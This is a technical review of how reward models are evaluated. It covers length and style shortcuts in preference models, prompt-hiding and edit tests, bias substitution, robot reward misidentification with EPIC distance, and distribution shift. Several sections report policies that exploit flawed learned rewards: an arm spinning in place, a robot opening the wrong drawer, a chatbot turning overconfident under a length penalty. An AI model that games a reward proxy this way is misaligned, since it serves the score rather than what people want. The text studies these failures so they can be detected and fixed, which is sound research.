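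On Stack, the balanced reward model was 8 points less accurate than the standard one, but the judges preferred the policy trained on it to the standard policy 57% of the time, and that policy's answers were much shorter. On RLCD, the policy trained on the balanced reward model won only 44% of comparisons with the standard policy.

### Accuracy where the shortcut fails

Comparing a model's overall accuracy with a rule's doesn't show how much the model relies on that rule. A model could score 3 points above the length rule by following it and correcting a few of its mistakes, or by ignoring length and using the content. Splitting the test pairs by whether the rule gets them right helps distinguish these cases.

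Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, split their test pairs this way. They trained reward models on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's data and tested them on about 5,000. People had chosen the longer response in 58% of the test pairs. The last column of the table averages the accuracies for the two groups, which gives the accuracy expected if people had chosen the longer response half the time.

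| Reward model | All pairs | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.8% |
| The same, with length correction | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.7% |
| Based on Gemma2-9B | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 64.2% |
| The same, with length correction | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| Always pick the longer response | 58% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

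The standard Gemma model's overall accuracy was 66.4%, but it did worse than guessing when people had preferred the shorter response. It would still beat guessing by 14 points if people preferred the shorter response in half the pairs, so it had learned more than to choose the longer response.

To correct for length, Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's score from length alone. They then trained the reward model further, penalising any correlation between its scores and those predictions. Overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on pairs where the shorter response was preferred rose by 9 points for one model and 19 for the other.

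The table also implies that the two standard models picked the longer response in about 65% and 69% of pairs, more often than people did. This doesn't prove that they overvalued length, because if 58% of people preferred the longer response in every pair, always picking it would give the highest accuracy. Exaggerating people's preference for length matters more when a policy is trained on the models' scores.

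### Other simple rules

In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) wrote rules based on features of the text and checked them against human choices. Each rule could abstain if the two responses were too similar on its feature. The table gives the share of pairs each rule decided and its accuracy on those pairs, for Anthropic's data and for MT-Bench, a smaller dataset labelled mostly by graduate students.

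| Rule | Anthropic: decided | Anthropic: accuracy | MT-Bench: decided | MT-Bench: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 89% | 52.4% | 95% | 70.0% |
| Less varied vocabulary | 51% | 53.7% | 62% | 61.7% |
| Harder to read | 75% | 52.7% | 69% | 60.5% |
| More positive tone | 84% | 52.4% | 70% | 59.4% |
| More numbers | 7% | 53.3% | 63% | 63.5% |
| Fewer offensive words | 1.3% | 60.0% | not used | not used |

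A reward model that scores 70% would be far ahead of every rule on the Anthropic data but no better than the length rule on MT-Bench. The rule about offensive words is right 60% of the time when it applies, but it applies to so few pairs that, with random guesses on the rest, it would score only 50.1% overall.

The rules also overlap. Hauptvogel and colleagues measured vocabulary variety by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. This ratio usually falls as a text gets longer, so the rule partly measures length again.

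*Preference learning in shades of gray* gave ten language models, used as reward models, four features in addition to the text: response length, signs of refusal, toxicity, and similarity between prompt and response. It didn't test the features alone. The text-only models stayed below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, while the best model with the added features reached 0.84. All four features can be computed from the text, so the gain suggests that the text-only models hadn't made full use of it. The gain doesn't show that annotators chose responses because of those features.

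Picking the longer response may do well on MT-Bench partly because the responses came from six chatbots of very different ability, and the better ones may have written more. A useful baseline is to pick the response from the chatbot that people usually prefer. If two chatbots are 100 points apart on a rating scale like the one used in chess, this rule gets 64% of comparisons between them right, and at 200 points it gets 76%. In RLCD the equivalent rule would score 100%, because the label records how the response was produced. If a reward model has learned chatbots' styles, as happened on PRISM, developers can test it on pairs where the same chatbot wrote both responses, since picking by chatbot scores 50% on them.

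The language model that developers start from is another baseline. If it can pick the chosen response 65% of the time when asked to, a reward model built from it that scores 70% has gained only 5 points from the preference data. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark described below, compares five dedicated reward models, which scored between 62.7% and 70.0%, with the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 66.8% when used as a verifier. A dedicated reward model can therefore do worse than a general one of similar size. Because Qwen had already been trained to follow instructions, the comparison doesn't show how well a language model would score before any such training.

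### Hiding or changing the prompt

Training a model on the responses alone is the most direct way to measure how well the labels can be predicted without the prompt. If it does nearly as well as a model trained on both prompts and responses, most of the accuracy could come from features of the responses that have nothing to do with what the user asked. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that ordinary training encourages this reliance on the responses alone, because it widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses without checking whether the prompt helped. They split the reward into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't.

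Removing the prompt from a finished model is easier, but it shows only how much that particular model depends on the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on models that score mathematical solutions for correctness, not human preference. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked the best. Averaged over four benchmarks, the picked solutions were right 66.5% of the time when the reward model was given the problem and 66.1% when it wasn't. A single solution was right 64.4% of the time, so hiding the problem removed only about a fifth of the gain from picking among 16.

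However, the reward model did respond to the problem when it was present. Replacing the problem's numbers with random ones changed the scores far more than deleting the problem did. A written solution also usually repeats the important facts of the problem, so a careful reader could often check the solution without seeing the problem. For mathematics, a good score without the prompt is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than it is for, say, requests for a short answer or a particular tone.

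In *RMGAP*, the correct choice depends on the prompt. A language model takes four responses in different styles and writes a prompt for each one, asking for its style. Response A should beat B under A's prompt and lose to B under B's prompt. A model that ignores the prompt must order them the same way both times, so it scores exactly 50% when each prompt's intended response is compared with the other three. The best reward model in the comparison above reached 70.0%. This result shows that these models did use the prompt, although the labels come from how the prompts were written, not from people's choices.

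*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested a wider range of substitutions, scoring each response under its own prompt, rewordings of it, related tasks, unrelated prompts and a generic instruction such as "Please respond." If a model's score depends on whether the response does what the user asked, the score should fall under an unrelated prompt but not under a rewording.

With the original prompts, the models' average score for the responses to each prompt had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human rating, depending on the model. With the generic instruction "Please respond." in their place, the correlation was between −0.03 and 0.15. The models had evidently used the prompts to predict which ones had received good responses. Pairwise accuracy can't measure this ability, because it only compares responses to the same prompt. An instruction this vague may also be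 unlike anything in the models' training data, which could explain part of the fall.

### Editing one feature at a time

Balancing data removes a correlation across many pairs. Researchers can also edit one feature of a single response and compare the model's scores before and after. If the edit changes nothing people care about, a large change in score suggests that the model relies on a shortcut.

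*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of length using grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct one. The original correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wordier versions 477. A model that judges only correctness should rank both correct versions above the incorrect solution equally often.

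None of the five reward models consistently preferred the correct solution regardless of its length. An older model usually chose the correct solution when it was wordy, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose incorrect solutions more often when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

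The researchers made a similar edit to test how models treat expressions of doubt. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and stated the incorrect one directly, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Doubt may be a fair reason to rank one correct answer below another, but not below an incorrect one.

Edits can also guide training. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to neutralise features such as formatting, wordiness and tone in the chosen response. Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 points above the rejected one before the edit and 0.3 points below it afterwards. The gap has moved by 1.5 points and the model's preference has flipped, so the pair gets less weight in that training step. *DynaCF* repeats this measurement throughout training. Measuring only once, before training, produced a worse model than ordinary training did, because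 the model had not yet learned the shortcuts when it was measured.

An edit can change more than researchers intend. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may sometimes remove useful information. When a language model makes a solution wordier, it may also introduce a mistake or make the reasoning harder to follow. A reader might reasonably dislike a 477-word explanation of a simple sum, but that wouldn't justify preferring a wrong answer.

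### Pairs matched for style

The public benchmark RM-Bench combines edits with a balanced test set. It starts with pairs of one better and one worse response, and a language model rewrites both in plainer styles. Each response then has three versions: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the better response with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons.

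The benchmark divides these comparisons into Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. The better response has a more elaborate style than the worse one in Easy pairs, a matching style in Normal pairs, and a less elaborate style in Hard pairs. A model that scores responses only on content should do equally well on all three.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used RM-Bench to measure and reduce the bias of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. They estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's loss on each group. They then calculated weights that should improve the Hard results at the expense of the Easy ones, and retrained the model with those weights.

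| Model or rule | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the more elaborate style | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Standard reward model | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Reweighted reward model | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, give a rough measure of how strongly style affected the standard model. Its accuracies of 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4% correspond to log-odds of 1.96, 0.88 and −0.31. Better content alone therefore contributed 0.88 and an advantage in style about 1.1, so style could outweigh content. After reweighting, style contributed about 0.4 and content 0.81.

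Average accuracy over the three groups hardly changed, because accuracy fell 14 points on the Easy group and rose 14 points on the Hard group, so the improvement on the Hard group can't be seen in the average. But Wang and colleagues chose the weights using losses on RM-Bench, so RM-Bench scores are not an independent test of the method. On RewardBench 2, the reweighted model scored 1.4 points lower than the standard one.

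### Finding features nobody thought to test

All of these tests require someone to suspect a feature first, and sparse autoencoders can help find features to test. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct another model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

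Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to a preference model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's data. They learned 32,000 features at each of six layers and estimated how much each one affected the scores. They then removed the 300 most important features one at a time to measure their actual effects.

Some features lowered the score when a response contained a web address, repeated text or the words "I don't know". Others raised it when someone said thank you or admitted a mistake. The researchers checked these findings by editing responses. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score considerably. Removing the matching features usually undid only part of the increase, so those features did not fully explain it.

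A commenter then counted web addresses in the training data. In 940 pairs only the rejected response contained one, and in 199 only the chosen response did. The rule "reject the response with a web address" is therefore right in 83% of these pairs, although they make up less than 1% of the data. The rule might reflect a sensible preference if most of the addresses were invented, but it would be a shortcut if the model also scored responses lower for including real, useful links.

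This preference model was small and fairly weak, and the researchers looked only at the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences. SteerRM, a 2026 method, uses the same technique, sparse autoencoders, to correct reward models without retraining. Wang and colleagues report that it raised one reward model's accuracy on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench by 10.3 points and lowered it on the Easy pairs by 5.5 points.

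### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Correcting one bias in a reward model can leave a policy free to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot against a public reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty made responses shorter, as intended. But the chatbot also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change from their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

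A fixed test set may not reveal this problem. Suppose a test set contains no responses that are both short and overconfident, and two corrected reward models give identical scores to every response in it. One model gives short, overconfident responses low scores and the other gives them high scores. A policy trained on the second model can learn to write such responses, but no measure computed from the test set can distinguish the two models in advance.

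Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds even if researchers know the true quality of every response in the test set. To find out whether a correction has worked, researchers have to examine responses from policies trained or selected with the corrected reward, and measure other features as well as the one they targeted. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature.

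### Telling a shortcut from a preference

Length can correlate with human choices without being a shortcut. Zhao and colleagues point out that people often want detailed answers, which take more space. Some users ask for a long answer outright. A reward model that ignored length completely might be less faithful to people's preferences than one that used it.

Testing how people react to the same edits would distinguish the two cases. Researchers could lengthen a set of responses without adding information, ask new annotators to choose between each response and its longer version, and compare their choices with the reward model's predictions.

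| Effect of the edit on people | Effect on the model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Score changes | The feature is a shortcut |
| Choices change | Predictions change by a similar amount | The model has learned a preference |
| Choices change slightly | Predictions change a lot | The preference is real, but the model exaggerates it |
| Choices change | None | The model has missed a preference |

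The comparison should use the model's predicted probabilities, because its choices alone can exaggerate a weak preference. If 60% of people choose the longer version, a calibrated model scores it about 0.4 points higher. A 2-point lead would mean the model predicts that 88% of people will choose it. About 200 comparisons on different prompts would usually be enough to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split.

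Annotators also need enough time and information to check what they care about. Suppose people in a hurry prefer the longer version, but people who have verified both answers choose each version equally often. The first group was then using length as a substitute for correctness, which they couldn't judge, and a model that rewards length has learned their shortcut. If people still prefer the longer version after checking, but choose the shorter one when the prompt asks for brevity, length is probably part of what they want. A good reward model should then change its scores with the prompt in the same way.

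## A robot study in which high test accuracy hid a wrong reward

Researchers who work with human labels can only estimate what people want, so they can't be certain whether a feature is a shortcut. In a simulation, they can write the true reward and compare it with what a reward model has learned. Tien and colleagues did this in 2022 with simulated robots. Their reward models ordered 93% to 98% of unseen pairs correctly, but robots trained to maximise the learned scores often failed at their tasks.

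The researchers use the term "reward misidentification" for this combination of low test error and poor behaviour. One common cause is causal confusion, in which a model relies on shortcuts.

### Three tasks with a known reward

In the first task, Reacher, an arm with two joints has to move its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The true reward for Reacher is

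reward = −(distance from fingertip to target) − (size of the action)²

The other two rewards also penalise distance and effort, and add terms for things like food eaten, food spilled and force on the person.

The researchers trained an expert policy on each true reward. They then recorded runs in which the expert took random actions 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time, so the data ranged from skilled to random behaviour. They labelled each pair of runs without human judges, by calculating the true reward of both and marking the run with the higher reward as preferred.

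A small neural network learned from 52,326 such pairs. It scored each step of a run from numbers such as positions, joint angles and forces, and the run's score was the sum of its step scores. Training ended when the validation loss had not improved for 10 epochs. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

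| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 95.4% | 98.7% | 95.4% |
| Test accuracy | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate of the policy trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate of the policy trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward of these two policies | 45.0 and 3.4 | 277.2 and 124.0 | 16.6 and 10.3 |
| True reward of these two policies | −42.7 and −5.6 | −27.4 and 128.9 | −47.2 and 248.4 |

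Most of the problems described in the earlier sections can't explain these failures. Test accuracy was within 3 points of training accuracy, so the models had not overfitted much. The test runs were separate from the training runs. The labels contained no errors, so the accuracy ceiling was 100%, and the inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward. The test pairs overlapped, which made the accuracy estimates less precise, but not nearly enough to explain the failures.

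The policy trained on the learned reward performed badly, yet in all three tasks it scored higher on that reward than the successful policy did. Reinforcement learning often fails to find behaviour that earns a high reward, but if that had been the problem here, the policy trained on the learned reward should have scored lower than the successful one.

In another task, HalfCheetah, policy training failed even though the learned reward ranked the policies correctly. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 86% for the policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward gave the worse policy 191 points and the better one 816, so training had failed to maximise it. The researchers think the model learned HalfCheetah's reward because that reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs.

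### How the rewards went wrong

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the training data, states with a high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, so the model learned a small positive weight on speed. A made-up example shows why a test would miss this. Suppose the learned reward is

−distance + 0.05 × speed

If speeds in the recorded runs stay between 0 and 4, the second term adds at most 0.2 and rarely changes which of two runs scores higher. But an arm spinning at a speed of 100 gets 5 points from that term, which more than makes up for missing the target. The real model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, yet it gave its highest score to an arm that was folded and spinning.

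In Feeding, the model learned the wrong relationship between the reward and a feature that does matter. One input was the spoon's position minus the mouth's, which is negative on one side of the mouth and positive on the other. The true reward depends on the absolute distance. But in nearly all the recorded runs, the spoon approached from in front of the face, where moving it forward always brought it closer. The model learned that forward is better, but not that this reverses once the spoon passes the mouth. The policy therefore moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

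The Itch Scratching model made the same mistake about direction. It also gave too much weight to the movement of two joints, and the policy turned the last section of the arm in circles while keeping its tip near the itch.

Hiding information from the reward model caused a different failure. When the researchers removed the inputs that described the food, the Feeding policy trained on the learned reward brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. A policy that also lacked these inputs but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the reward model needed the information to learn the task even though the robot could do the task without it. When the inputs were included, the policy trained on the learned reward reached 97% in this comparison, up from 60% in the main experiment, so the size of the Feeding failure depends a good deal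 on the set-up.

### What made the rewards better or worse

Eight of the 13 numbers that describe each moment in Reacher have no effect on the true reward. Removing these distractors greatly improved the policy but raised test accuracy only slightly. The policy's performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors left in. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the main error involved a relevant feature.

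Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. Policies improved steadily with model size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher, a moderate increase in model size helped, but a further increase made the policy worse than the one from the smallest model.

The researchers also simulated four kinds of imperfect annotator. One chose according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities and so mislabelled just under 3% of pairs. Another gave less weight to the early part of a run, a third skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and a fourth made a random mistake 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. With the Bradley–Terry annotator and the one that skipped pairs, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse policies than models that had trained on less data and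 reached 98.5%.

This complicates the finding that reward models tolerate many flipped labels, because those experiments measured accuracy. Label noise can leave a model's ordering of familiar pairs almost unchanged and still change its scores for behaviour that the data doesn't contain.

In the Itch Scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the arm far enough from its last point of contact and doesn't press too hard. More data, a larger network, perfect labels and removing distractors all failed to produce a policy that could do this. Performance improved dramatically when the researchers added one input indicating whether the robot had just scratched. The model could already have worked this out from its other inputs, but it had not learned to combine several variables that matter only together.

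### Locating the error with EPIC distance

To find out where a learned reward was wrong, the researchers used EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a measure that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A direct comparison of two rewards can mislead, because rewards that look different may favour the same behaviour. Doubling a reward changes nothing about which policy is best. Neither does adding a bonus of the form

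γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s and s′ are the states before and after an action, Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A robot that collects this bonus by moving towards a goal loses it again by moving away.

EPIC first cancels out such bonuses by adjusting each reward with averages over random states and actions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards:

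EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. It depends on the states used to calculate the correlation, so Tien and colleagues measured it on states from the reward model's training data and again on states from policy training. The table gives each distance from the true reward, with the corresponding correlation in brackets.

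| Learned reward | On reward-training states | On policy-training states |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 (0.89) | 0.598 (0.28) |
| Larger network | 0.210 (0.91) | 0.707 (0.00) |
| Feeding, perfect labels | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.130 (0.97) |
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.136 (0.96) | 0.164 (0.95) |
| Feeding, food visible | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.309 (0.81) |
| Feeding, food hidden | 0.684 (0.06) | 0.699 (0.02) |

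The larger network matched the true reward slightly better on the training states, but its scores had no correlation with the true reward on the states the policy reached. Held-out pairs come from the same kind of runs as the training pairs, so testing on them could only have made the larger network look better. The same reversal occurred with noisy labels, but the differences were too small to explain much of the damage to the policy. Hiding the food made the reward wrong on both sets of states, so researchers could have detected that error without training a policy.

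Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward a policy loses by maximising the learned reward instead. The proof assumes that the states used for the comparison cover those that the best policies for both rewards would visit. Recorded runs without fast spinning don't meet this condition. To show the danger of poor coverage, they built a reward called Mirage for a simple maze. It matches the true reward except near one spot that a randomly moving agent rarely reaches, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on random behaviour but 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert behaviour. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward itself.

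EPIC is mainly useful for diagnosis in simulations, because it needs the true reward or a good substitute. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also points out that EPIC's averaging step can evaluate a learned reward outside its training data, where the values are inaccurate.

Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the policy close to the training data, in case the errors lay outside it. They trained another network to distinguish training states from states the policy visited, and used it to penalise the policy for moving away from the training data, but the policies got worse. The penalty came from a fixed network with errors of its own, which the policy could also exploit.

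### How far the result generalises

The high test accuracies are less impressive than they look because the runs varied so much in quality. If the 60 test runs were spread evenly over the six levels of randomness, 1,500 of the 1,770 pairs would compare runs from different levels. If less random runs also always earned more true reward, a model that detected only how randomly the robot moved would get all 1,500 right and, by guessing, half of the other 270, for an accuracy of 92.4%. Randomness and reward won't match this neatly in practice, but the 92.8% accuracy for Itch Scratching may show little more than an ability to tell skilled movement from flailing.

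Reporting accuracy separately for close and distant pairs can reveal this. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) does so for a model that predicts robot rewards from camera images. The model's accuracy was above 80% for pairs whose true rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the full range, and lower outside that range. Harder pairs would also have made Tien and colleagues' test stricter, but without examples of spinning arms, the test still couldn't have shown how their model scored them.

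The main networks had only two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units, and started with no knowledge of the world. A reward model built on a large language or vision model might already represent concepts such as "scratched" that the small networks failed to learn. The labels were perfect, however, which made the task easier than learning from people. More data sometimes helped. Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 6% to 60%, but in Reacher the policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

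Preference learning sometimes succeeds in simulations. In the maze experiments by Gleave and colleagues, policies trained on a reward learned from synthetic preferences scored −5.6, close to the −5.2 scored by policies trained on the true reward. They also did well after the researchers moved the maze's wall.

Another limitation is that the researchers gathered all their labels before training the policy. If they had labelled some runs of the spinning arm, the reward model should have learned that spinning is bad. In a preliminary experiment, they tried labelling runs during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 runs from the latest policy, labelled every pair of new runs and every pairing of a new run with an original one, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. Test error was very low, but the policies remained poor.

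A shortage of new labels can't fully explain the result. Even with the largest starting dataset, each round would add 3,285 pairs, and after 50 rounds the new pairs would outnumber the original ones by about three to one. However, only 45 of the pairs added each round compared two new runs. The policy may also have moved from one error to the next faster than the labels could correct them. The experiment shows that collecting new labels doesn't always fix the problem, but it tested only one way of collecting them.

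### Later work on reward confusion

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) planted misleading features in six small grid worlds. In one, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water indicates success, but the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere.

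Whether a model learned the real goal or the misleading one often depended on the random seed. On a task with lava to avoid, standard training gave an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five seeds. The researchers' own method, which chose the runs that would be most informative to rank and placed each in a complete order, averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. They describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, but the variation between seeds is a reason not to judge a training method by one successful seed.

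Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested a simpler confusion, between size and colour. A robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in training the larger cube always had the same colour for a given task. For picking up a cube, a standard model's accuracy fell from 98% to 54% when the colours were swapped. The accuracy of a model that used camera images fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. These last two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model had looked only at colour.

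Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped the standard methods, because every new pair contained the same coincidence. Training on four tasks, in which the larger cube was sometimes red and sometimes blue, helped more. The best results came from adding a reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". This method splits the model's representation of a run into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, and trains the model to explain the preference by the first part. With images and four tasks, its accuracy after the colour swap was at least 96%. However, the reasons were synthetic and always correct, whereas people may not know or state their real reasons.

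### Robot reward models in 2026

Many newer robot reward models judge a video of the robot against a written instruction. They start from large vision-language models instead of the tiny networks and hand-picked inputs of the 2022 study. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three such models with people's rankings of real robot runs. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% on using tools. They often gave high scores to runs that made visible progress but spilled something or hit an obstacle. The researchers blame training data that consists mostly of successes. Showing one model videos of real failures raised its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks.

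Other evidence suggests that accuracy is a useful guide. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained policies on three simulated tasks with reward models of different quality. Held-out accuracy, measured by the average error in predicting progress on a five-point scale, correlated at 0.83 with the policies' performance. But the reward models were an untrained base model and checkpoints from different stages of training, so the correlation shows that a well-trained reward model works better than a poorly trained one. This doesn't conflict with the 2022 result that very accurate models can still differ in what they reward.

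General-purpose models seem especially easy to exploit. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when robots trained on rewards from models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed, it was mainly because they had learned unsuccessful behaviour that the models scored as successful. In an assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

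Developers can notice a failure like that by checking whether the robot succeeds. But the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) notes that better performance doesn't by itself prove that a reward is faithful. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case where success and a serious error increased together. They studied Robometer, a reward model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had trained on over a million robot and human runs, including many failures. The training also included pairs in which one video showed the wrong task.

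The robot's job was to open the middle of several drawers. Robometer scored a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one 85% of the time. Training the robot on these scores raised its success rate from 17% to 27%, but it also opened the wrong drawer in 25% of runs, up from 14%. Training on the simulator's own success signal raised the success rate by about 14 percentage points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% of trials.

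The 85% figure hid the problem because only about a sixth of the original failures involved the wrong drawer. Robometer scored a success above one of those just 54% of the time, compared with over 90% for other failures, in which the robot usually achieved little. Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a standard result about policies that are penalised for moving away from their starting behaviour. The best such policy changes the probability of each run as follows:

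new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of the runs it can replace. Wrong-drawer runs scored 0.61 on average and successes 0.64, while the average over all runs was 0.32. Training therefore favoured both, even though successes scored higher.

Developers can therefore make a check before training. They run the starting policy, label the outcomes, and see whether any harmful outcome scores above that average. The check was right in all nine of the researchers' experiments, and they made seven of those predictions before training. Someone has to name the harmful outcome first, and the check can't predict behaviour that the starting policy never shows, such as the spinning arm.

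The researchers also found a fix for training in simulation. After each run, they put every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, rendered the images again and scored the new images instead. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no extra reward, and the success rate rose about as much as it did with the simulator's own signal.

Krack and colleagues reduce the risk differently. They use a true success signal as the main reward and add their model's predictions only as a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). In theory, errors in such a bonus can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. This guarantee doesn't strictly hold for a model that sees only camera images, which may not show the full state. The method also works only where developers can detect success without the reward model.

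## Accuracy on new prompts, new responses and new people

The simulated robots failed in situations that the recorded runs didn't contain. A preference model can also be applied to unfamiliar data even if no one trains a policy on its scores, for example when users make new kinds of requests or a developer switches to a different chatbot. A difference between a model's training data and the data it is applied to is called a distribution shift. Four kinds matter for preference models, and each needs its own test set.

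| What changes | How to build the test set | What a fall in accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Use prompts on another topic or in another language, with the same chatbots and labellers | The model's rules work only for familiar requests |
| Responses | Keep the prompts, and reword the responses or have another chatbot write new ones | The model relies on the wording or style of familiar responses |
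| Preference asked for | Keep the responses and change what the prompt asks for | The model applies one taste to every request |
| People | Keep the prompts and responses, and collect labels from other people | The model has learned tastes that the new people don't share |

Changes in prompts, responses and people often occur together. For example, a company that opens its chatbot to users in another country gets both new prompts and new people.

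### Translated prompts and responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to separate the effect of new prompts from that of new responses. They tested a public reward model on pairs of English summaries that people had compared. Then they machine-translated the original posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the same labels. The table averages the results for the three languages.

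| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered the model's accuracy by 6.6 points, or about 30% of its advantage over guessing, but hardly changed its confidence. If the calibration error came entirely from overconfidence, the model's average confidence equals its accuracy plus that error, which is 86.8% on the English pairs and 85.7% with translated summaries. By the same calculation, translating only the posts lowered average confidence to 81.1%. Confidence fell more than accuracy did, so calibration improved.

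In a second experiment, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. With light scrambling of the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell enough that the model was better calibrated than on the original text. Good calibration is easy on gibberish, because giving both options about 50% is enough. LeVine and colleagues also doubt that the original labels still apply to badly scrambled text. Translation raises a milder form of this doubt, because the labels came from people who read the English summaries, and a poor translation can spoil the better summary.

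Accuracy fell surprisingly little even when the posts consisted of random words. A small fall isn't always a good sign, because a model that makes little use of the prompt will look robust to new prompts, yet you need the post to tell whether a summary is faithful.

The researchers also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the two scores alone, using

energy = −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Given one pair with translated summaries and one English pair, this measure picked out the translated pair about 73% of the time. For translated posts the figure was 63%. One weakness is that the measure depends on the overall level of the scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix.

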